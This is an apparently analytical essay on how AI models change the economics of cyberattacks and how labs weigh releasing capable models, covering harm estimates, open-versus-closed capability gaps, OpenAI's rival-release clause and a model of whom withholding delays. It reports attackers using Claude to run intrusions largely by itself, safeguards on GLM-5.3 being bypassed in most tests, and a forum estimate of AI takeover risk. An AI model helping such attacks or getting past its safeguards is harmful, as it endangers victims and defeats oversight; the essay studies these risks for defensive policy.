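But victims can lose much more than attackers gain. For ransomware attacks on small firms, Murray and colleagues estimate an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, including attacks where the victim pays nothing, and recovery costs of $650,000. If poorer victims have similar recovery costs, total harm depends more on the number of targets than on how much each is worth to attackers.

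The formula has several weaknesses. A power law can't continue indefinitely towards smaller values, because attackers eventually run out of targets. A model also rarely cuts the whole cost of an attack tenfold. In the earlier example of a $100,000 operation, making exploit development ten times cheaper reduced the total to $37,000. That would multiply the number of worthwhile targets by 1.6, 2.7 or 7.3 for the three exponents, instead of 3, 10 or 100.

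Finally, the formula assumes that every target costs the same to attack, but rich organisations usually have better defences. This difference can make the number of worthwhile targets grow more when costs fall. For example, if the cost of an attack rises with the square root of the target's value, a tenfold fall in costs multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by 10²ᵃ.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

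In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users seem to come to no harm each year, although many protect themselves badly. They answer that someone who attacks everybody at once has to make a profit on average. Finding one careless user isn't enough, because the attacker also pays for the attempts that fail.

Their example is a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Such accounts exist, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. As an invented example, suppose each name costs 50 cents to find, and one name in 10,000 opens an account containing $2,000. The attacker spends $500,000 to steal $200,000. Halving the cost still leaves a loss of $50,000, but at 5 cents a name the attacker makes a profit of $150,000. The number of attacks may therefore stay the same through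 several cost reductions, then jump when the attack becomes profitable.

Attackers also have to find their targets. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who prey on internet users need either attacks whose costs scale well or an efficient way to find viable targets in a large population. If one firm in 1,000 is worth attacking and it costs $5 to check each firm, the search costs $5,000 per target before the attack begins. A model that checks each firm for 5 cents reduces this to $50, and it needs no hacking ability to do so.

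According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people, so they need victims of above-average value. That value also has to be visible to outsiders and concentrated in a few people. A language model weakens both conditions because it makes tailored attacks cheaper and can search for signs of wealth that were too tedious for a person to look for.

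### What else limits the number of attacks

Attackers may not have time to attack every target worth attacking. Murray and colleagues estimate that a ransomware gang targeting small firms spends only a few thousand dollars a month on software and equipment, and that its main cost per successful attack is the share of the ransom it owes the ransomware's operator. They conclude that these costs don't determine how many attacks the gang makes, and they see no shortage of vulnerable firms. Their best estimate is that a ten-person group makes about 200 attempts a year. A model would increase that number by saving the group time, even if it saved no money on tools.

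The number of willing criminals is another limit. By the same estimates, each member of such a group makes about $150,000 a year after costs, while a cybersecurity professional in Russia earns a salary of about $30,000. But Murray and colleagues estimate that there are only about 200 ransomware groups of this size. If hacking skill were the only obstacle, the higher income should attract many more people.

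Some of the experts consulted said the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Gangs also depend on their reputation, because a threat from an unknown group is less credible. Other experts thought newcomers could do without an established operation by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. A model that writes malware would help these newcomers more than it would help someone who lacks criminal contacts.

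More attacks also draw more police attention. After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, its average payout fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, according to figures that Murray and colleagues collected. But the number of ransomware groups naming victims rose from 43 to 68, so the police may have scattered the attackers without greatly reducing their number.

Then the gang has to collect the money. Only about 30% of negotiations end in a payment, and the experts pointed out that this depends on company policy and on professional negotiators, who may negotiate better than a model. The gang also has to launder the ransom. Services that mix cryptocurrency to hide its origin charge only about 1–3%, so the fee matters less than the risk that investigators trace the money. A gang that can safely launder only 20 ransoms a year gains little from a model that lets it collect 40.

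Many of these limits don't apply to people who attack for a cause. Someone who only wants to do damage doesn't need to launder money or choose profitable targets. If the cost per attempt falls tenfold, they can make ten times as many attempts on the same budget, unless they run out of time or are caught first.

Governments respond to cheaper attacks in yet another way. In two of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, a state prepares to cut off electricity in a future crisis but wants to avoid full-scale retaliation. Cheaper attacks could let it gain access to more power companies in advance, without making it more willing to use that access. Break-ins could therefore increase for years with little visible harm before causing a great deal at once.

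### An estimate for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate how AI changes every part of the formula. They split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, and modeled nine attack scenarios.

| Attacker | Scenarios | Effect of autumn 2025 AI on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and altered invoices | Largest rise |
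| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; selling access to companies | Rise in both |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Rise in the first two, fall in the third |
| A leading state-level hacking organisation | Sabotage of a smaller or a larger electricity company | Rise in both |
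| The top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Fall |

For each scenario they first estimated the harm without AI, which took a lot of guesswork. For ransomware against small firms, they assumed 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide, of which about 200 are groups of ten. They then estimated what share of these groups attack firms of the right size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and get in through a software flaw (29%), which left about 10 groups. If each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected harm is about $102 million a year. But they thought the number of such groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

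To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked by difficulty. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and then to estimate each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This took the experts so much time that the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. The model answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

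With autumn 2025 models, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when attackers had a hypothetical model that could solve even the hardest tasks. More skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than others, and no single factor explained most of the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. The simulated experts, much like the human experts, thought the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts.

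The two decreases are probably not real. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers somewhat. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowers an average that depends on a few very costly cases.

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the simulated experts' estimates of success rates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other scenarios, the published results for them are too low.

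The simulated experts' most likely figure for the annual harm from ransomware against small firms was $103 million with the AI of autumn 2025 and $196 million with the hypothetical stronger model. But the 90% range for the first figure runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so the uncertainty is far larger than the predicted increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions without further validation.

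The estimates are also a poor guide to the effect of one release. They compare a world with AI to a world without it, while a lab needs to know what its own model adds. They leave out improvements in defence. The study's "current" models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, compared with about 93% for the best models by mid-2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. On that benchmark, today's models are closer to the study's hypothetical stronger model.

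### From $500 billion of cybercrime to a limit on access

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to a release decision. They ask how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through an API, and how much a lab would have to restrict access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and reputational damage. They divide the total among five tiers of attackers.

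| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | Harm added by public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4 | Zero-days against well-defended organisations, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
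| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, attacks on a national scale | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Password phishing shows how they calculate the last column. They assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, and that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the new attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. That figure leaves out any help the model gives to people who were already phishing. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the total added harm would be $35.2 billion.

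Anterola and colleagues compare forms of release by multiplying the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public API. They assume a factor of 2 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For a public API with strong filters, the factor is between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the tier. For trusted access, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. This puts the added harm at $135.8 billion a year for open weights, $39.3 billion for a filtered API and $0.3 billion for trusted access.

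To stay below $1 billion a year, the lab has to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). Filters that stop half of the misuse fall far short of this target. The target changes with the baseline, from about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year to 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

### How far to trust the 1.5%

Most of the inputs are the authors' assumptions, as they acknowledge. They chose the number of attacks, success rates and damages in each tier so that the total came to $500 billion, so these aren't independent estimates. They also cite no measurements for the exposure factors. Trusted access meets the target because they assumed it blocks almost everyone. A lab would still have to show that its own programme does so.

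The result also depends little on how well the model can hack. Anterola and colleagues set the success rate for tier 3 at 60%, the rate Mythos Preview achieved on "The Last Ones". By their estimate, a model that never completed that attack would still add about $49.9 billion, because about 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other attacks in the two lowest tiers. A lab that withheld only advanced hacking abilities would barely affect that part of the estimate.

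The model leaves out defenders' use of AI. When the authors assume that better defence cancels 75% of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total falls to $30.7 billion. If it cancels all the added harm in those tiers, $18.3 billion remains. The added harm exceeds $1 billion in every version, but that threshold is low, at only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. A good translation tool might increase cybercrime by that much by helping fraudsters write in other languages.

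The $1 billion figure comes from laws in California and New York that require AI companies to address catastrophic risks. California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes over $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues instead add up the harm from a year of separate attacks. Nearly two million phishing victims who lose $10,000 each suffer enormous harm in total, but no single case comes close to meeting the legal definition. The paper therefore uses $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

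Under the paper's assumptions, only the two kinds of attack in tier 5 cause more than $1 billion of damage on average. Multiplying the extra attempts at these attacks by their success rates gives about 0.0026 additional successes a year, or one every 380 years. So the model that exceeds the annual limit 68 times over would almost never cause a catastrophe in the legal sense.

That conclusion is also fragile, because the authors don't count any help AI gives to the states already in tier 5. They assume only that it brings in less skilled attackers, most of whom fail. If a model raised those states' success rate from 10% to 11%, it would add $3 billion in harm a year, about 300 times the figure in the table. A lab worried about catastrophes would learn more from studying how much a model raises that success rate than from refining the estimates for phishing.

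### Recorded losses and incidents

The FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. The total is about 3% of the $500 billion baseline, but the FBI counts only losses reported to it, while the baseline covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. Even so, some of Anterola and colleagues' assumptions look high next to the FBI's total. They assume that, without any help from AI, there would be six successful attacks a year on critical infrastructure, at $3 billion each. Those attacks alone would cost $18 billion, more than all the losses in the FBI's total.

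Their model also gives a prediction for 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards in April. With the factors for a filtered API, an AI system of that ability would add about $33 billion of harm in a year. This is twice the FBI's total for 2024, but less than 7% of the global baseline. Global estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out such an increase, because the baseline could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

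Ransomware payments are easier to count. Chainalysis's total hardly changed in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by 50%, so the average payment per claimed attack fell by about a third. This fits the view of Murray and colleagues' experts that victims' finances and policies limit what attackers can collect. But a steady total doesn't show that the harm stayed the same, because a firm that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems.

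Recovery costs vary too much from year to year to settle the question. Murray and colleagues cite Sophos surveys in which the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to $2.73 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025. Nobody could tell from these figures whether AI had made each attack 10% more damaging.

Records of misuse show a clearer trend. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only accounts with enough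 detail to analyse.

About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware or other tools, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. In the second half of the year, the use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for exploring accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9%. Murray and colleagues had predicted the largest increase in harm from phishing. The decline doesn't necessarily contradict their prediction, since phishers can use almost any model and may have had little reason to use Claude.

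These data cover what people asked Claude to do but don't measure what victims lost. A few cases may account for much of the losses. The attacker with the highest score used about 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk attackers, but had built software that let Claude carry out much of the operation by itself. Guru and colleagues report that this attacker broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

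## What attackers could get without the model

When Anthropic bans an attacker's account, the attacker can often switch to another model. The harm people do with a model can therefore be much larger than its marginal risk, which is only the harm its release adds. To estimate marginal risk, a lab has to work out what the same people would have done without the model.

### A framework for marginal risk

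Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
2. establish how much risk already exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws
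4. look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, on subjects including phishing, cyberattacks, biological weapons and faked sexual images. Six were incomplete. Four, including those on cybersecurity and biology, offered no evidence that open models added to the existing risk. For example, researchers had found that open models give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues conclude only that these studies can't show by themselves that open models have made the world more dangerous, not that the studies were wrong.

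The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make them easily and many of these models run on a phone. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too.

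That conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look weaker now that models write working exploits overnight and anyone can download a capable model.

The marginal risk of a release also depends on what the lab compares it with. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 successful attacks a year with existing tools, offering a new model through an API would add 200, and publishing its weights would add 260. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is then 260 attacks a year compared with no release, but 60 compared with the API. A lab should use the lower number if it already offers the API, and the higher one if it hasn't released the model in any form. Kapoor and colleagues warn against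 assuming that an API is safe, because its safeguards can fail.

They also acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision. It offers no way to weigh the marginal risk against the benefits of release, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. A lab can follow all six steps correctly and still contribute to a large increase in risk, because the baseline rises with every release.

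### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so a test of the original version may understate what attackers could get from it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous work, as they describe in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking exercises. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this kind of worst-case test crucial for open-weight releases.

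The specially trained model did worse than o3, OpenAI's best closed model in the comparison, and o3 was itself below the level at which OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

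The comparison with other open models matters more for marginal risk, because attackers could already download those models and remove their safeguards. OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers, where it could monitor and ban users, so an open model slightly worse than o3 could still give attackers something new. The comparison with o3 mainly showed that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's capability threshold. Since gpt-oss passed both comparisons, we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss had been above the threshold but no better than other open models.

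The scores are now out of date. A lab that repeated the test in December 2026 would compare its model with the open models of 2026, so a model much more dangerous than gpt-oss could pass.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI has measured the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. For each new open model, it looks for the closed model that it matches and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI published results for 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

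| Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $12.50 | $0.28 |

On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2's gap was larger, at almost seven months. AISI concludes that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI may slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

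For routine hacking tasks, an attacker's cheapest substitute for a withheld model may be an open one. GLM-5.2 did the same work as Opus 4.6 for 60% less, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did the same work as Opus 4.5 for about 98% less. These comparisons use advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models in a pair always solve. They don't show what an attacker would have to pay for the hardest tasks, which only the best closed models can do.

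A lag in months can also make the difference in ability look smaller than it is. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. The same lag matters more when closed models improve faster.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But this score gives credit for partial progress. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So in July, no open model they had tested was a good substitute for the best closed models at full code execution, the most valuable part of the work.

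That changed within weeks. In August the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judge that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their judgment. GLM-5.3 scores about as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that it could produce a working attack on Firefox for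 about $1,000 of computing. That isn't the price of a zero-day, because the model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

The harm from GLM-5.3 is harder to see. Lambert (2026) had argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that releasing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. A month is a short time to judge by, because attackers need time to build a new model into their operations, and many victims discover a break-in late or never report it.

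Closed models have moved further ahead of open ones. The two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardened network did so in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one of the best open models only 93 days behind as of 3 December, but it compared general ability, not hacking.

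### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Open models may have been able to do part of Mythos Preview's work from the start. AISLE, which sells AI security tools, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If they can, attackers had less to gain from Mythos Preview than Anthropic suggested in its announcement.

The objection is that recognising a flaw in a piece of code that somebody has picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or self-contained pieces of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises that flaw 90% of the time, but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, which produces about 500 false alarms across the program. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs an hour to check each one, checking them all costs $30,000. A better model that wrongly flags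 0.1% of the sound functions produces only about ten false alarms, which cost $600 to check. A test that shows both models only the flawed function would not reveal this difference.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The model can often build an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Epoch AI is less sure that it finds many flaws that earlier models would have missed. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was more advanced than earlier tools.

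The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after some of them gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much more. To tell how much of the rise came from a more capable model, researchers would have to give an older model and a newer one the same budget and the same whole programs to search.

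The evidence is clearer for exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures the ability to write exploits. The 90% range was 3 to 13 months. In April 2026, the model's marginal risk therefore came more from writing exploits than from finding flaws.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

A lab's own safeguards also do less good if attackers can switch to an equally capable model without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause for this case. If another developer releases a system that reaches one of OpenAI's High or Critical thresholds, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

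- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it announces the change publicly
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this

OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May.

The clause has a reasonable basis. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, such as security staff who need to test an exploit. If every attacker can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards hinder those users without preventing attacks.

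Fortune (2025) presented the change as a loosening of policy. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause refers to adjusting safeguards, not to releasing models, but weaker requirements could let OpenAI release a model it would otherwise have had to delay.

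More basically, OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets the conditions. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival also means little if the rival has almost no safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. If several labs adopted the same clause, each could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

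The condition about overall risk therefore matters most. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of 1,000 attempts at misuse, so 100 succeed. If OpenAI relaxes the safeguards until they stop only 25%, 750 succeed. If half of the additional 650 would otherwise have succeeded with the rival's model, the change adds 325 successful attempts overall. If all of them would have, it adds none. OpenAI would need good evidence about how many attackers would switch to the rival's model, which a test of that model's abilities can't provide.

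### Ten small cuts in cost

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose labs consider a cut of 25% in the cost of attacks large enough to justify withholding, and that each of ten releases cuts the cost by 20%. Every release passes the test. But the baseline falls each time, so the cost after ten releases is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of what it was at the start. An attack that cost $100,000 now costs about $10,700, a fall of 89%. A single release with the same effect would have failed the test by a wide margin.

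Harm that appears suddenly is also hard to attribute. In the earlier example of bank accounts and dogs' names, a name cost 50 cents and the attack became profitable below 20 cents. If each release cuts the cost by 20%, a name costs 20.5 cents after four releases and 16.4 cents after the fifth. In a marginal analysis, the first four releases count as harmless and the fifth accounts for all the harm, although each cut the cost by the same percentage.

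This doesn't prove that any one lab should have withheld its model. If each model makes a different step of the attack cheaper, the savings accumulate, and withholding one model leaves the final cost 25% higher, at about $13,400. But if each new model does the whole attack more cheaply than the last, withholding the fifth keeps the cost at $41,000 instead of $33,000 only until the sixth comes out, and the final cost is the same. Which attackers would have to wait for the sixth is a separate question.

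Labs could limit the total fall in several ways. The table assumes that five labs make two releases each, that all of them follow the rule, and that the limit is 50%.

| Rule | What the lab measures | Releases that pass | Total fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal test | Fall compared with today's substitutes (limit 25%) | All 10 | 89% |
| Baseline fixed at a date | Fall compared with the tools of that date | First 3 | 49% |
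| Cumulative limit for each lab | Sum of the falls caused by its own releases | All 10 | 89% |
| Joint limit across labs | Sum of the falls caused by everyone's releases | First 3 | 49% |

OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline for biology. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind similarly compares against a world without generative AI, and a rival's release can't raise either baseline.

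The drawback of a fixed baseline is that a lab may withhold models that add nothing to what attackers can already get. If someone publishes open weights that cut the cost of an attack by 90%, a 50% limit measured from a fixed baseline still blocks every other model of similar ability. That does little to stop attackers and can hurt defenders, who also use these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

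A cumulative limit avoids this problem, because a model that only matches its rivals uses up none of the lab's allowance. It would work if one lab made all ten releases, since the fourth would take the total cut past 50%. But with five labs, each cuts the cost by only 36% and none reaches its limit. New companies would also start with a full allowance. A fair version would give credit for better defences too. If software makers fix enough flaws to raise the cost of attacks by 25%, that cancels one 20% cut.

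A joint limit solves the problem of having several labs only if all the important developers take part. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and has so far left out open ones. Open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, so a limit that covered only closed models would keep attackers' costs up for less than a year. The labs would also have to agree on how much each release had cut the cost of attacks, and the evidence for that is still poor.

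A single lab can't enforce a joint limit, but it can compare its model with both what was available on a fixed date and today's substitutes. If the cost of an attack has fallen by 89% since 2021 and the new model accounts for only the last 20%, attacks have become much more dangerous, but withholding this model won't bring the old costs back. The lab should warn defenders about the whole 89% and decide whether to withhold the model based mainly on the last 20%. OpenAI's framework combines the two comparisons in a similar way for biology. The 2021 baseline determines whether a model counts as dangerous, and under the marginal-risk clause, rivals' releases can affect how strong its safeguards must be.

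### Expected deaths from open models in biology

The first open model at a dangerous level matters most under any of these rules, because nobody can recall it and it becomes the baseline for everyone else. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that open models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

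The estimate compares a world with such open models to one where only closed, well-safeguarded models have this ability. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the post's count killed about 30 million people. The author thinks open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. The author stresses that the figure is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to carry out such an attack.

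From the history of epidemics since 1900, one commenter calculated that the existing risk averages 2.36 million deaths a year at today's population, so the estimated additional 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%. Although that percentage is small, at $1 million to $10 million per life the added deaths amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year. The author doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

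Yet the author doesn't recommend campaigning against releasing these models. The author argues that open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could reduce the chance that AI systems escape human control. Because the author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, even a small reduction could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely could accept every other number in the post and reach the opposite conclusion.

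The author would also oppose open release of more capable models, such as those that can greatly speed up AI research or the design of new biological weapons. At the lower level, the author recommends removing dangerous virology material from the training data, which they guess might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. The benefits of open weights would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

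## Whom withholding delays

The ratio C₁/C₀ measures only what attackers save, but a release also makes defence cheaper. If a model can find a serious flaw for $500, it can do so for a company that wants to fix it as well as for a gang that wants to exploit it. When a lab withholds the model, both sides have to find a substitute, and whichever finds one sooner has an advantage until the other catches up. So a lab has to compare how long withholding delays attackers with how long it delays defenders.

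### Three groups and four policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this comparison. It has three groups of people:

- skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who look for a substitute if they can't get the model
- opportunistic attackers, who act mainly when access is easy
- defenders, a large and scattered population of companies and software maintainers

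The lab chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted or gated service
- a defender-first window, after which the lab publishes the weights with safeguards
- open weights with safeguards, published immediately
- open weights with minimal restrictions, published immediately

Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove the safeguards from open weights, but that the safeguards still put off many opportunistic attackers.

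Under controlled access, skilled attackers and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time, at rates of λ_S and λ_D a year respectively. The average wait is 1/λ years. A substitute can come from a rival's release, a theft or a leak, among other routes, and the rates of separate routes add. For example, if a rival's release takes two years on average (a rate of 0.5) and a theft takes five (0.2), the combined rate is 0.7 and the average wait is about 1.4 years. Commey's baseline sets λ_D at 0.7 and λ_S at 0.95, so skilled attackers wait a little over a year on average.

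### When restriction favours skilled attackers

After t years, the chance that a group has a substitute is 1 − e^(−λt). At the baseline rates, skilled attackers have a 61% chance after one year and defenders a 50% chance. To cover the longer term, Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have a substitute, and discounts later years at a rate ρ. The total is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

which rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives skilled attackers more access than defenders exactly when

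λ_S > λ_D

or in words, when skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

If the lab releases the model, everyone has access at once. At the end of the first year, skilled attackers are 39 percentage points more likely to have the capability than they would have been under restriction, and defenders are 50 points more likely. Defenders therefore gain more than skilled attackers, but release also helps opportunistic attackers, who in Commey's view usually have even fewer substitutes than defenders. If they have none, their chance of having the capability rises by the full 100 points.

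Suppose that with full access to the model, defenders could prevent $10 billion of harm a year, skilled attackers could add $6 billion and opportunistic attackers could add $4 billion. At the end of the first year, release lets defenders prevent about $5.0 billion a year more than they could under restriction, but it also adds $2.3 billion of harm from skilled attackers and $4.0 billion from opportunistic ones. Release therefore raises total harm by more than $1 billion a year, even though restriction favours skilled attackers over defenders. If opportunistic attackers could add only $2 billion, release would reduce total harm.

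The model may also be more useful to skilled attackers than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, skilled attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so releasing it still adds more to their capability than to defenders'.

Withholding a capability takes nothing from an attacker who already has an equally good model, such as a state with its own AI developers. It may also leave defenders without a useful tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough harm by other attackers to outweigh that loss.

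### How fast defenders have to be

A defender-first window is useful only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance that a defender finishes in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. The first and last rows of the table use Commey's figures.

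| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
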